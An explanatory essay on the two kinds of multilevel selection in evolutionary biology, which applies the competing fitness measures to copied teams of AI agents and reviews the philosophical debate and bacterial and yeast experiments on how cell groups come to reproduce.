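# Two kinds of multilevel selection and how to count the fitness of AI agent teams

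## What are the two kinds of multilevel selection?

Multilevel selection is natural selection at more than one level of organisation at the same time, for instance among the cells inside organisms and among the organisms themselves. Biologists use the idea to study organisms that live in groups, such as ants in colonies or mice in small breeding populations. An organism's fitness is, roughly, the number of offspring it can expect to leave. A group's fitness could be the average number of offspring its members leave or the number of new groups that descend from it, and a group can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Biologists call selection on the average success of members multilevel selection of the first kind (MLS1), and selection on the number of new groups multilevel selection of the second kind (MLS2).

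Anyone who asks which teams of AI agents succeed over time faces the same choice, because people can copy the agents in a team or copy or split the whole team.

### The conditions for natural selection

Darwin's argument about organisms also applies to other things. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced it to three principles: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour; the different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and the contributions of parents and offspring to later generations are correlated. While all three hold, the population evolves.

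Lewontin later reworded the principle about parents and offspring. In the 1985 version, which *Evolution and Natural Selection* reprints, relatives must resemble one another in the trait more than they resemble strangers, and offspring in particular must resemble their parents. This wording is easier to apply because an observer can check whether a trait passes from parent to offspring without first measuring anyone's reproductive success. The conditions are thus variation, differences in reproduction, and heredity.

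Lewontin's principles require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or culture. The principles also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

The principles don't limit what can count as an "individual". If "population" replaces "individual" in Lewontin's three sentences, they describe how one population can come to make up a larger share of its species. Molecules can satisfy the principles too. Lewontin recounts experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues let strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, multiply in a test tube with a copying enzyme. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant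 mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. The strands varied, they passed their differences on, and the difference changed how fast they multiplied when the substance was present. But if the earliest complex molecules on Earth formed by chance condensation and did not serve as templates for making more of themselves, natural selection could not have acted on them, however much they differed, because they did not reproduce.

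One of Lewontin's two well-documented cases of selection above the level of the organism is the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected in Australia. Years later, researchers tested virus from the wild on laboratory rabbits and found that it had become milder. Mildness gives a virus particle no advantage inside a single rabbit, but mosquitoes carry the virus from host to host, and they do not bite dead rabbits. A viral population that kills its rabbit quickly therefore dies out with it, and the milder populations remain to spread.

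Lewontin thought that cases like the rabbit disease must be fairly frequent, but that selection among populations needs special conditions, such as small populations or populations that often die out. Populations usually form and disappear over many lifetimes of their organisms, and they resemble their parent populations less faithfully than organisms resemble their parents, so selection among populations should usually be slow. Lewontin also wrote in 1970 that direct evidence for selection on units other than the individual was almost entirely missing. Since then, according to the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), laboratory, field and breeding experiments have shown that selection among groups can be very effective at producing evolutionary change.

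### Members, collectives and AI agent teams

A *member* (often called a "particle" in the literature) is a lower-level unit, such as a cell, a beetle or an AI agent. A *collective* is a higher-level unit made up of members, such as a cluster of cells, a group of beetles or a team of agents. The terms are relative, since a mouse is both a collective of cells and a member of its breeding group.

An AI agent is a language model run with instructions, tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks in several steps. An AI agent team is several such agents working on a shared task under set roles and coordination rules. Each agent has written instructions and an underlying model, which it may share with every other agent in the team. The roles, the coordination rules and usually a shared memory belong to the team as a whole. The roles divide the work, so that one agent may plan, another write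 code and another check the result. The rules settle who passes work to whom, who may overrule whom and when the job is finished. The shared memory consists of files, notes or a task list that all the agents can read and add to. Copying an agent means starting another one with the same model and instructions. Copying a team would also mean reproducing the roles, the rules and perhaps the shared memory, so someone could copy every agent in a team without copying the team.

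### The two measures

Several biologists and philosophers distinguished the two senses of group fitness during the 1980s. The names in use today come from a 1988 paper by Damuth and Heisler. In a 2005 paper and a 2006 book, the philosopher Samir Okasha applied the distinction to how new kinds of organism evolve. Some biologists think this process involves a shift from the first kind of selection to the second.

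In first-kind selection, a collective's fitness is the average number of offspring members per member, so fitness at both levels is measured by counting members. The traits tracked are also those of members. For example, an investigator might study whether cooperative cells are becoming more common among all cells. Michod explains in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* that the members are the focus in this kind of selection, and the group provides the context in which selection acts on them.

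In second-kind selection, a collective's fitness is the number of offspring collectives it leaves. Members still have their own fitness, counted in members rather than collectives. An observer tracks the traits of collectives to see whether one type is becoming more common among them. Such a trait may be an average over the members, like a herd's mean running speed, or something no single member could have, like the herd's size.

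The literature is somewhat loose about the first measure. *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation* (Bourrat, 2023) introduces it as the total number of offspring members a collective produces, but then calculates with the average per member. The total and the average give the same ranking when collectives are equal in size, but may not when sizes differ, because a big group can leave many offspring in total while each of its members leaves few. Fitness here always means the average.

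Mayo and Gilinsky (1987), in *Models of Group Selection*, made the same distinction a year before Damuth and Heisler, using the names "group-individual fitness" and "group-group fitness". They imagine two groups of beetles, one flying and one flightless, in which the flying beetles leave more offspring each. But the flightless group produces 100 new groups on average, and the flying group only 10. The flying group therefore has higher group-individual fitness, while the flightless group has higher group-group fitness. Mayo and Gilinsky caution that, under both measures, fitness is the average a group or organism of a given type would achieve over many hypothetical trials, not the result of a single run, which depends partly on luck.

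Damuth and Heisler thought much of the quarrelling over group selection arose because investigators were pursuing different goals without noticing. Philosophers still dispute whether the two measures correspond to two processes in nature or are two ways of describing the same process.

The two measures also require different records of descent. To compute the first, an observer must know which collective each member lived in and how many offspring it left, but not whether those offspring later stayed together, scattered, or joined strangers. The second requires lineages of collectives, so the observer must be able to tell which older collective produced each new one. Lewontin recognized in 1970 that a population's survival is easy to define, as not going extinct, but that its reproduction is harder. He settled on the budding off of new colonies that share the characteristic property whose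 evolution is in question, a definition that already includes some heredity. Mayo and Gilinsky separate reproduction from heredity. Collectives can differ in how many offspring collectives they leave even if the offspring do not resemble them, but sustained evolutionary change requires that they do.

### Altruism in divided populations

The classic use of the first measure is to explain altruism, which in this literature means behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises the fitness of others. Within any one group, altruists should have lower fitness than selfish neighbours, who take help and give none. In 1975 Wilson proposed a model in which altruists can still spread, because groups with more of them contribute more offspring to the next generation.

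An invented example shows how both things can be true. Two groups have ten members each, and every member would leave two offspring if nobody helped. Each altruist gives up one of its own offspring to produce five extra, spread evenly over all ten members of its group, including itself. In a group with eight altruists, this help adds four offspring per member, so each altruist leaves five and each selfish member six. In a group with two altruists, it adds one per member, so each altruist leaves two and each selfish member three.

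The altruists' share falls within both groups, from 80 to 77 per cent in one and from 20 to 14 per cent in the other. But the mostly altruistic group leaves 52 offspring and the mostly selfish group leaves 28. Altruists make up 44 of those 80 offspring, so their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 55 per cent. The first measure is the average number of offspring per member, which is 5.2 in the mostly altruistic group and 2.8 in the mostly selfish one.

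The result depends on how the altruists are distributed. If each group had held five altruists and five selfish members, the altruists' share would have dropped to 44 per cent. *Strong* altruism leaves the altruist worse off in absolute terms. The altruism in this example is strong because the altruist gives up one offspring and gets half of one back. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* states the general rule that strong altruism can evolve only if altruists tend to be grouped with other altruists. *Weak* altruism, in which the altruist gains but gains less than its neighbours, can spread even when groups form at random.

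Groups in Wilson's model do not have offspring groups. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* describes the model this way: the groups disband after a generation, their members disperse and mix, and new groups form from the mixture. A new group may contain descendants of every old one, so the mostly altruistic group has no definite number of offspring groups, and the explanation of altruism does not need such a count.

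Groups can also differ in their averages when the grouping itself has no effect. Michod takes up an old example of deer that differ in running speed. If the deer form herds at random, some herds will by chance have faster deer and better average survival, although each deer would have run just as fast alone. The altruism case is different because a member's fitness depends on its companions.

### Species selection

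The standard case for the second measure is species selection, in which the collectives are whole species and they reproduce by speciation, the splitting of one species into two. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, writes that the study of evolution above the species level mainly concerns this second kind of selection, meaning differences in how well species and larger branches persist and multiply.

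Jablonski's main example is geographic range. Some species occupy a long stretch of coast and others a single bay. Species with wide ranges tend to survive longer. Among bivalves (clams and their relatives) on the two coasts of North America, the range a species had in the Pliocene, about three to five million years ago, helps predict whether it survived. More controversially, range may also affect how often species split. Related species have ranges more similar in size than expected by chance, so range size is heritable at the species level. Geographic range therefore satisfies Lewontin's three conditions, with species in place of organisms.

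Range is also a trait of the species, since no single clam has a geographic range, whereas each animal in a herd has its own running speed. One species may spread widely because its members tolerate many temperatures, another because it follows a temperature that happens to be widespread, and a wide range is associated with survival in either case. Strict biologists reserve the term "species selection" for traits like this one. Jablonski uses "effect macroevolution" for cases where a trait of organisms, such as body size, drives the splitting and extinction of species.

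Counting members would be a poor substitute for counting species here. A species exists as long as some of its members do, however many there are, and Bourrat points out that one species could split less often than another and still accumulate more members.

### Team A and Team B

A small example with AI agents compares both counts. Team A and Team B have four agents each. An operator makes three copies of every agent in Team A and sorts the 12 copies into two new teams of six. The operator makes two copies of every agent in Team B and sorts the eight copies into four new teams of two. The original agents then stop running.

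| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the parent team | 4 | 4 |
| Copies of each agent | 3 | 2 |
| Copies in total | 12 | 8 |
| Agents in each offspring team | 6 | 2 |
| **First measure** (copies per agent) | **3** | **2** |
| **Second measure** (offspring teams) | **2** | **4** |

Team A wins by the first measure and Team B by the second, and both results are valid. In the new generation, 12 of the 20 agents (60 per cent) descend from Team A, but only two of the six teams (33 per cent) do. The first figure measures how far the instructions of Team A's agents have spread, and the second measures how far its way of organising a team has spread, provided that the new teams have kept their parent's organisation.

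If the operator instead pools all 20 copies, shuffles them, and divides them into five teams of four, the first measure stays at 3 for Team A and 2 for Team B. The second is no longer defined, because most of the new teams will contain copies from both original teams.

With the teams kept separate again, simple arithmetic shows where the disagreement comes from. Let *n* be the number of agents in a parent team, *w* the average number of copies per agent, *Y* the number of offspring teams, and *s* the average size of those teams. There are two ways to count the copies, by the agents they came from and by the teams they went into, and both must give the same total:

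*n* × *w* = *Y* × *s*, and therefore *Y* = *w* × (*n* / *s*).

For Team A this is 4 × 3 = 2 × 6, and for Team B it is 4 × 2 = 4 × 2. The second measure therefore equals the first multiplied by the ratio of parent size to offspring size. That ratio is two-thirds for Team A, whose offspring teams are larger than their parent, and 2 for Team B, whose offspring teams are half the size of theirs. Team B's ratio is three times Team A's, so Team B scores higher on the second measure even though it leaves only two copies per agent and Team A leaves three.

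If team size is constant, *s* equals *n*, the ratio is 1, and *Y* equals *w*, so the two measures rank the teams the same way. If the operator had kept to teams of four, Team A's 12 copies would have made three teams and Team B's eight copies would have made two, so A would have won 3 to 2 by both measures. Bourrat makes the same point with a collective of ten members that leave two offspring each, whose 20 offspring make two collectives of ten. The rankings also agree when team size changes, as long as the ratio is the same for every team. For example, if all teams split into teams half their size, the second measure is double the first.

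When team size is fixed, leftover copies can make two teams tie in the number of new teams they produce, but they cannot reverse the teams' ranking. For example, a team of four that leaves 14 copies can fill three new teams of four, with two copies left over, so it ties with a team that leaves 12 copies.

A reversal therefore requires that some teams' offspring grow or shrink relative to their parents more than other teams' offspring do, which is hard to sustain over generations. Bourrat describes two types of collective much like Teams A and B. One type produces two offspring collectives with three times as many members in total as the parent, and the other produces three offspring collectives with twice as many. In such a case, the two measures can differ permanently only if a collective's size can change without limit and doesn't affect how many offspring collectives it produces. Team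 B reaches a limit almost immediately. Its offspring teams have two agents each. If each of those agents leaves two copies and the copies again form four teams, every team in the next generation has only one agent. That agent's two copies are too few to form four teams.

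## Are these two processes or two ways of counting one process?

The two counts can disagree for at least a generation, as they do for Team A and Team B, but philosophers and biologists dispute what this means. If the two kinds of selection are separate processes, which one is acting on a population of AI teams is a factual question. If they are two ways of counting one process, the question is more like asking whether a road is really five miles long or eight kilometres long.

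Okasha defends the view that the two kinds of multilevel selection are two processes. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and the biologist Benjamin Kerr treat them as models of a single system. Gardner and Bourrat argue, in different ways, that the counts agree when done properly.

### Can a collective succeed independently of its members?

Okasha wrote in 2006 that the two kinds of selection are "causal processes which either do or do not occur". In 2011 the philosopher Waters questioned whether Okasha meant two processes or two ways of modelling one. According to Bourrat, Okasha insisted that the difference is factual and conceded only that an investigator's interests may determine which process to study.

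Okasha faces a difficulty because a collective consists of its members, so nothing about it can change unless something about them changes. Philosophers call this dependence *supervenience*. It seems to imply that selection among collectives is just selection among members, described in less detail.

Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, sets out Okasha's answer before rejecting it. Okasha agrees that a collective's fitness depends on properties of its members, but argues that those properties need not be the members' own fitnesses. A person's fitness, for example, does not depend on how many cells they have. AI teams could work the same way. An operator might start more copies of a team because its agents divide the work well, regardless of how many copies each agent leaves.

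To test this, Bourrat asks whether a collective's fitness could stay constant while the fitness of one of its members changed. If it could, Okasha would be right. Bourrat thinks it could not, as long as collectives have a maximum size. Fitness is an expected rate of reproduction in a given environment, so it concerns the long run. Suppose altruistic cells live in groups of at most 100 and are taking over a population. A million altruists need at least 10,000 groups, so altruists cannot take over while their groups die out. Likewise, in the example of the human body, extra cells that die with the body add nothing to the long-run success of a cell lineage, which continues only through the person's children.

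Okasha's best reply is the example of species, which have no fixed maximum size. Bourrat accepts that the two counts could in fact differ for species. But the difference would disappear if species with fewer members died out sooner and split less, and Bourrat leaves that question to biologists. Okasha's position is therefore much easier to defend for species than for cell clusters or AI teams, whose size usually affects how they reproduce.

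Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, give a different reason to think that something factual changes. An evolutionary transition in individuality is the evolution of a new reproducing individual out of units that once reproduced on their own, as when cells formed many-celled organisms. Shelton and Michod define the *counterfactual fitness* of a cell in a group as how well it would do if it lived alone. Their models draw on a family of green algae with both single-celled and colonial species. A cell that invests more in growth grows faster but is more likely to die, so a solitary cell does best with an intermediate investment. In a colony, the number of cells also helps protect each cell from dying, which can change the best investment.

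Shelton and Michod assume that only selection at the group level can produce traits that make a cell worse at living alone. During a transition, a cell's fitness in the group may stay high while its counterfactual fitness, the fitness it would have alone, falls to zero. They call the two levels "decoupled" in this sense.

That is a real change in the cells, and an experimenter could measure it by separating them. But the measurement would compare a cell in two environments, inside and outside the group, so it does not contradict Bourrat's claim about fitness in a single environment. The change does not require the second kind of selection either, because in Wilson's model of altruism, being in a group changes a member's fitness even though the groups have no offspring groups.

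### Two models of one system

Godfrey-Smith and Kerr's 2013 account does not require two processes. They begin with cases where an investigator can switch between two descriptions without losing anything, just as a viewer can see one drawing as a duck or a rabbit. They call this *gestalt switching*.

The altruism example in the previous section allows such a switch. One description lists how many offspring each kind of member leaves in each group. The other lists the average number of offspring per member in each group and how many more offspring its selfish members leave than its altruists. Anyone who knows how many altruists each group contains can calculate either set of numbers from the other. Both descriptions predict the same rise in the altruists' share of the population.

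In *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, Bourrat (2023) describes how Godfrey-Smith and Kerr extend this idea to a whole transition in five stages. Members begin to interact, then form collectives, which then become more cohesive. Up to this point the two descriptions contain the same information. In the fourth stage, the investigator tracks how common each type of collective is but still measures success in offspring members. The model fully changes from the first kind of selection to the second only in the fifth stage, when the investigator measures success in offspring collectives, using a new fitness value with no necessary connection to the fitness of members.

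Bourrat mostly agrees with this account but thinks it doesn't explain why anyone should start tracking collectives or why fitness should move to their level. Godfrey-Smith and Kerr point to the modeller's choices and interests. But biologists think of the origin of many-celled life as something that happened in the world, and it would have happened whatever anyone chose to model.

A defender can reply that the facts about a population limit which models fit it. Godfrey-Smith (2006) argues in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions* that a full understanding needs both perspectives, but that it is a mistake to describe a population in terms of groups when it has no real groups. The paper's example is a population on a grid, where each individual affects the fitness of its four neighbours. An individual affects its neighbour, and that neighbour affects the next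 one along, but the first does not affect the third, so there is no natural place to draw a boundary. If a chain of such effects were enough to put individuals in the same group, the whole population would be one group, with no other group to compete against.

Someone could instead treat every individual as the centre of its own cross-shaped group of five. Each individual would then belong to five groups, and its offspring would be counted five times. In the four groups where it is not the centre, three of the four neighbours that affect its fitness would be outsiders. Altruism, which people often explain by group selection, can still evolve on the grid without groups if altruists tend to live next to one another. Godfrey-Smith allows some overlap between groups, provided that their boundaries are reasonably clear. The grid example answers the objection that investigators are free to choose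 either model, but it does not explain why they should eventually count offspring groups.

### Weighting offspring by what they will leave

Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, proposes using *reproductive value* for both counts. An offspring's reproductive value is its expected long-term contribution to future generations, so offspring with poor prospects count for less. A group's reproductive value is the sum of its members' values, so adding up the values of a parent group's offspring members gives the same total as adding up the values of its offspring groups.

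In the example of the two AI teams, Team A left 12 copies in two teams of six, and Team B left eight copies in four teams of two. Suppose the operator resizes every team to four agents before the next round, deleting two agents at random from each team of six and duplicating both agents in each team of two. Team A then has eight descendants and Team B has 16. Each of Team A's 12 copies is worth two-thirds of an agent (8/12), because the operator deletes one in three, and each of Team B's eight is worth two agents (16/8).

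If the operator never resizes teams and copies agents regardless of which team they are in, every copy counts equally, and A still leads 12 to 8.

The operator could also go halfway, trimming teams of six to five and expanding teams of two to three, and from then on copying all agents equally often. B would then lead by 12 to 10. Counting copies would wrongly put A ahead by 12 to 8, and counting teams would greatly overstate B's lead, at two to one.

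| What the operator does next | Worth of one copy | Worth of one offspring team | Total for the parent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizes every team to four | A: 2/3, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 8, **B: 16** |
| Goes halfway, to five and three | A: 5/6, B: 3/2 | A: 5, B: 3 | A: 10, **B: 12** |
| Never resizes | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 6, B: 2 | **A: 12**, B: 8 |

In every row, the worth of one copy times the number of copies equals the worth of one team times the number of teams. The unweighted counts are correct only in special cases. Counting members works when members of different groups have equal prospects, as when the operator never resizes. Counting groups works when small groups go on to produce as much as large ones, as when the operator resizes every team to four. Gardner considers both conditions unlikely in nature when groups differ in size, but an AI operator could easily impose either.

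Gardner calculates the weights as if inherited differences had no further effect. A useless gene that happens to be common among animals in good condition will spread for a while, and Gardner does not want to count that spread as natural selection. The weights in the table likewise reflect what the operator does to teams of a given size and exclude any tendency of Team A's agents to form large teams again.

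Gardner also applies reproductive value to cancer, which biologists often describe as a conflict between levels, in which tumour cells outbreed their neighbours while the patient dies. A tumour usually dies with the body and contributes nothing to distant generations, so Gardner argues that its cells have no reproductive value and that their spread is not natural selection in Gardner's strict sense. The exception is a cancer that passes between bodies, such as the facial tumours that Tasmanian devils transmit by biting, which Gardner would treat as a separate parasite.

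One reply to Gardner is that the method removes the disagreement by requiring a forecast. Whether a copy in a team of six is worth two-thirds of an agent or a whole one depends on what the operator will do next. If the operator resizes teams this month and stops next month, the worth of every agent already running changes. The two simple counts are cruder, but an observer can make them without a forecast.

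Gardner also identifies a more serious limit. Individuals' prospects may differ for reasons other than their genes, such as age, sex or caste, and Gardner calls each such category a class. The calculation compares individuals only within a class, so if a group contains several classes, there may be no meaningful way to combine the results into one fitness for the group. Gardner imagines a parasitic wasp that lays one male and one female egg in a caterpillar, where the two siblings compete for food. The siblings clearly form a group, yet it is unclear whether selection among such groups can occur.

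The problem disappears if all members of a group are genetically identical, or if the classes within each group do equally well relative to others of their class. A team of a planner and a checker could have the same problem as the wasps if operators copied planners and checkers at different rates for reasons unrelated to their instructions.

### Collectives as summaries

Bourrat traces most disagreements between the two counts to a mismatch in what they cover. One fitness may cover a different environment or a shorter period than the other. For example, the cells of *Dictyostelium* slime moulds feed separately and later gather into a body with a stalk. Cells that end up in the fruiting body may leave descendants, but those in the stalk leave none. Projecting forward the rate at which the cells divide while feeding would therefore give the wrong answer for both. Counting whole bodies over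 the full life cycle would do better because it includes this later change.

Bourrat argues this formally with the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into parts. If the fitness of collectives must depend on the fitness of their members, the equation for the second kind of selection contains the equation for the first, plus terms for the mismatch in measurement. Those terms are zero when both fitnesses refer to the same environment.

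This leaves the puzzle that Bourrat found in Godfrey-Smith and Kerr's account. If biologists could, in principle, describe everything in terms of cells, why do they treat organisms as individuals at all? Bourrat answers with *coarse-graining*, which means simplifying a description by discarding detail, as when someone rounds measurements to the nearest centimetre. Some simplifications are better than others. In one of Bourrat's examples, three neighbouring cells move at 240, 220 and 200 degrees. Describing them as a single larger entity moving at 220 degrees works well, because the error is at most 20 degrees for any cell. If the cells move at 350, 240 and 80 degrees, the average is about 223, and the error for one of them is 143 degrees.

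The general test compares two predictions. An investigator can predict what each member will do and then summarise the results, or summarise the members first and predict from the summary alone. If the two predictions are close enough, it is reasonable to treat the collective as an individual. One match is not enough, because separate cells swimming towards the same patch of food would look like a single body until something else, such as light, sent them in different directions. For a real organism, the two predictions should stay close across many traits and environments.

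Summaries also save effort. Suppose a computer can perform 100 operations, and predicting one step for one entity takes one operation. It can then predict ten steps for ten members, or 50 steps if two collectives can stand in for them. Predicting 50 steps member by member would take 500 operations. In experiments on bacteria that evolve to live in groups, researchers often cannot measure enough single cells in the time available, so they measure colonies. Bourrat concludes that biologists switch to counting collectives when following the members takes too much effort or is impossible. The collectives then have what Bourrat calls a quasi-ontological status, meaning investigators can safely treat them as if they were separate things.

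Critics can object that this makes individuality depend on the observer's computing power, since some organisms would count only as groups of cells if the observer had a faster computer. Bourrat accepts that levels are levels of description and that the acceptable error depends on the context. The argument from practical limits also applies unevenly to AI teams. Agents run on computers, where an operator can log every copy of every agent, so not knowing what happens to the members is a weaker reason for counting teams than for counting colonies. Predicting how dozens of agents will interact may still take a lot of computation.

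A better reply is that a long transition may not provide the single environment required. Bourrat notes that a cell type specialised for reproduction inside a many-celled body would lose out in a world of single cells, so fitness measured at the end of a transition is no guide to fitness at the beginning. Okasha could respond that each measure is correct in its own setting, and Bourrat thinks Okasha leans this way in recent work. Bourrat objects that this would make it hopelessly difficult to explain anything that spans several levels, and that it would fit poorly with what Okasha told Waters. The first objection is about convenience and does not prove that there is only one process.

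Bourrat's argument also applies only to collectives that consist entirely of their members. If a collective and its members overlap only partly, Bourrat agrees that their fitnesses need not be connected, but adds that the observer is then simply studying two partly different things. This may often be true of AI teams. If a team's roles and rules are in a file that belongs to no agent, an operator could keep the file and replace all the agents, or keep the agents and delete the file. The file's success would then not be a sum of the agents' successes, even with Gardner's weights.

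Gardner has an answer for some traits that appear only in groups. A bull has no udders but carries genes for milk yield, and an agent's own instructions could likewise include a rule that has an effect only when the agent works with others. But this answer does not cover a rule that no agent carries.

### Lineages and inheritance

For collectives of limited size that consist wholly of their members, Gardner and Bourrat have the stronger case, and the choice between the two measures is largely a choice of how to count. Other questions about collectives may be more substantive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several questions that people tend to confuse when they ask about the "unit of selection", including which entities selection acts on as wholes, which entities reproduce, and which entities have adaptations. A group can be a unit of selection without having adaptations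 of its own. Gardner argues that groups will look designed to maximise their fitness only if selection inside them has almost stopped, for instance because their members are clones.

Whether lineages of collectives exist is also a question of fact. Each of Team A's new teams had a single parent team, but most of the teams made from shuffled copies did not, and no method of weighting could change that. Bourrat thinks the distinction between the two kinds of selection is tied to whether collectives reproduce in their own right or new ones appear merely as a by-product of their members' reproduction.

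Teams can have lineages without inheritance. An operator might build each new team entirely from one parent team's agents but write its roles and rules from scratch. Each team would then descend from a single parent, but its organisation need not resemble that parent's more than any other team's. Comparing the teams would show whether it does, and the result would be the same whether fitness was measured in agents or in teams. *Scaffolding individuality* (Griesemer and Shavit, 2023) treats inheritance at the level of a community as something that may evolve after the community has become an individual. If this is right, collectives could have parents for many generations before they reliably resembled them.

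## How have groups of cells come to reproduce in the laboratory?

Selection on the number of new collectives requires collectives that leave descendants. Animals and plants are collectives of cells that do so, but their ancestors were single cells, and the first clumps of cells had no means of making more clumps. *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (Black, Bourrat and Rainey, 2019) points out that it is circular to say reproduction evolved because the clumps that reproduced left more clumps, since this assumes that some clumps could already reproduce.

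The circularity can be avoided if single cells already have some trait that happens to split groups into smaller groups, or if the surroundings do the splitting. Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Individuality Through Ecology*, call the first explanation internalist and the second externalist, and expect biologists to need both. Laboratory experiments provide examples of each.

### The patch model

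The externalist proposal, *ecological scaffolding*, is that outside conditions make groups vary, reproduce and resemble their parents before the groups can do any of this by themselves. Black and colleagues describe a pond in which bacteria form floating mats around reeds. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate. Now and then a mat sinks, and cells from a surviving mat can drift over and start a new one on the empty reed.

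Their mathematical model simplifies this to patches of food, each settled by one cell. The cell divides, its descendants eat the food, and mutations make some of them divide faster or slower. Once the food is gone, the population shrinks. At a fixed time, an outside force such as wind or a tide carries cells to new patches, one cell to each, and the cycle starts again. A patch with twice as many living cells at that time will, on average, found twice as many new patches.

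The patches now meet Lewontin's three conditions, even though the cells have evolved no trait to bring this about. The patches differ from one another, they leave different numbers of new patches, and a new patch resembles its parent because the founding cell passes on its growth rate.

Dispersal in the model amounts to pooling all the living cells and drawing founders at random. Each patch has one founder and therefore exactly one parent patch, so lines of descent between groups stay intact, unlike with the mixing in Wilson's model of altruism. The two measures of fitness also agree if the observer counts founders, because every patch starts with one cell.

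Which cells succeed depends on when dispersal happens. Black and colleagues began with cells whose numbers peaked 16.5 time units after founding, and followed 200 generations of patches. When dispersal came at 10 units, while food was still plentiful, fast-growing cells supplied the most founders, and the growth rate rose to the highest value the model allowed. When dispersal came at 30 units, fast growers had already run out of food and were dying, so patches of slower cells had more survivors left to disperse. The growth rate fell, even though fast-growing mutants still beat slow cells inside every patch.

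Black and colleagues do not regard these patches as organisms. Changes in the cells' growth rate fully explain what happens to the patches, and without patchy food and dispersal, the patches would no longer reproduce or have heredity.

A second version of the model adds sterile cells, which eat but cannot divide or disperse, rather like the body cells of an animal. The chance that a dividing cell produces a sterile one can itself evolve. It fell to zero when sterile cells did nothing useful, but rose to about 8 per cent when they helped other cells to disperse and dispersal came late. In that case the collective has some influence over its own reproduction. But the modellers stipulated that sterile cells help, so the model shows that such help would spread once it existed, not how it would arise.

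### Mats of bacteria

The closest laboratory counterpart to the reeds is a set of glass vials containing *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that uses oxygen. In unshaken broth, the oxygen soon runs out below the surface. Mutants that overproduce a glue stay together after dividing and form a mat at the surface, where they can reach the air. Other mutants then stop making glue. Biologists call them cheats because they benefit from the mat without using resources to hold it together. As cheats multiply, the mat weakens and eventually collapses.

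Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, used the cheats as seeds for new mats. A single glue-making type founded each mat. After six days the mat had to be intact and had to contain cheats, which the researchers moved to a fresh vial. Over the next three days the cheats had to give rise to glue-makers again, at first by chance mutation. The researchers then picked one colony of the most common glue-making type to found the next mat.

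In a first trial they started 120 lines and did not replace the ones that failed. All 120 had died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats had not produced enough cheats by day six.

For the main experiment, they divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving line picked at random from the same population. This happened about five times per generation in each population. In the rare cases when all eight lines failed, a line from another population replaced them. After ten generations, every population had living lines.

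The evolved lines were better than their ancestors at producing new mats in competition with a marked strain, but their mats contained fewer cells. Hammerschmidt and colleagues took this as a sign that selection was moving from cells to collectives, though some of them have since revised that interpretation.

A control experiment used the same vials, schedule and replacement of failed lines, but glue-makers founded both phases and the researchers discarded the cheats. These lines also became better at leaving new mats, but their cells improved too, by enough to explain the lines' improvement. They became slower to produce cheats, whereas the lines that needed cheats had become quicker. Since only the type of founding cell differed, the difference must have come from the alternation between two forms and not simply from the copying of successful lines.

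In the most successful line, the cells had become quicker because a mutation had damaged the machinery that repairs copying errors in DNA. Errors became common wherever the same DNA letter repeats, including in a run of seven Gs in a gene that controls the glue. An extra G switches the gene off, and losing it switches the gene back on. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the repair machinery, the line passed through the cycle more slowly and less reliably.

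In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) continued this line for another ten generations, with the switch either working or disabled. They used standard vials and vials about twice as wide, in which mats hold together less easily. Each of the four combinations of switch and vial had 48 lines, in six groups of eight. In the first generation, 40 of the 96 mats in wide vials collapsed, compared with three of the 96 in standard vials.

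The lines without the switch or the familiar vials nearly went extinct. Every survivor at the end descended from one vial in the second generation, where a mutation in another repair gene had made switching fast again. Without that mutation, according to Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues, all 48 lines would have been extinct by the third generation.

In standard vials, the lines without the switch seem to have succeeded mostly by luck. In one group, seven of the eight lines failed in the fifth generation, and copies of the eighth replaced them. The surviving line had 11 living descendants by the end of the experiment, but fitness tests gave no compelling evidence that selection was responsible. The lines that kept the switch, also in these vials, rarely died, and their performance got worse. The researchers suspect that so few deaths meant little selection between lines, so selection among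 the cells inside each line eroded the traits that lines need.

In these experiments the researchers moved the cells, chose a single founder for each mat and made extra copies of surviving lines. The bacteria changed from mat to seed and back, first through chance mutations and later through a heritable switch. Black and colleagues think that the evolving lines have come to depend less on the scaffold. This is true of the change between mat and seed, but the researchers still made every transfer in the last generation, so the switch is not evidence that a mat could found another mat unaided.

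### Yeast clusters that break apart

Groups of snowflake yeast divide without an experimenter's help. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* (Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2015) describes how this yeast arose from single-celled baker's yeast. The researchers grew ten populations from one clone. Every day they let the liquid stand briefly and kept only the yeast that settled fastest. Clusters of cells are larger than single cells and so sink faster. Within 60 daily transfers, clusters had displaced the single cells in all ten populations.

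The clusters form because daughter cells fail to separate from their mothers. A gene called *ACE2* normally turns on the genes that cut the two apart. Five of the ten populations had mutations that altered the *ACE2* protein. Deleting the gene from the single-celled ancestor produced snowflakes, and putting one working copy into an evolved snowflake turned it back into single cells.

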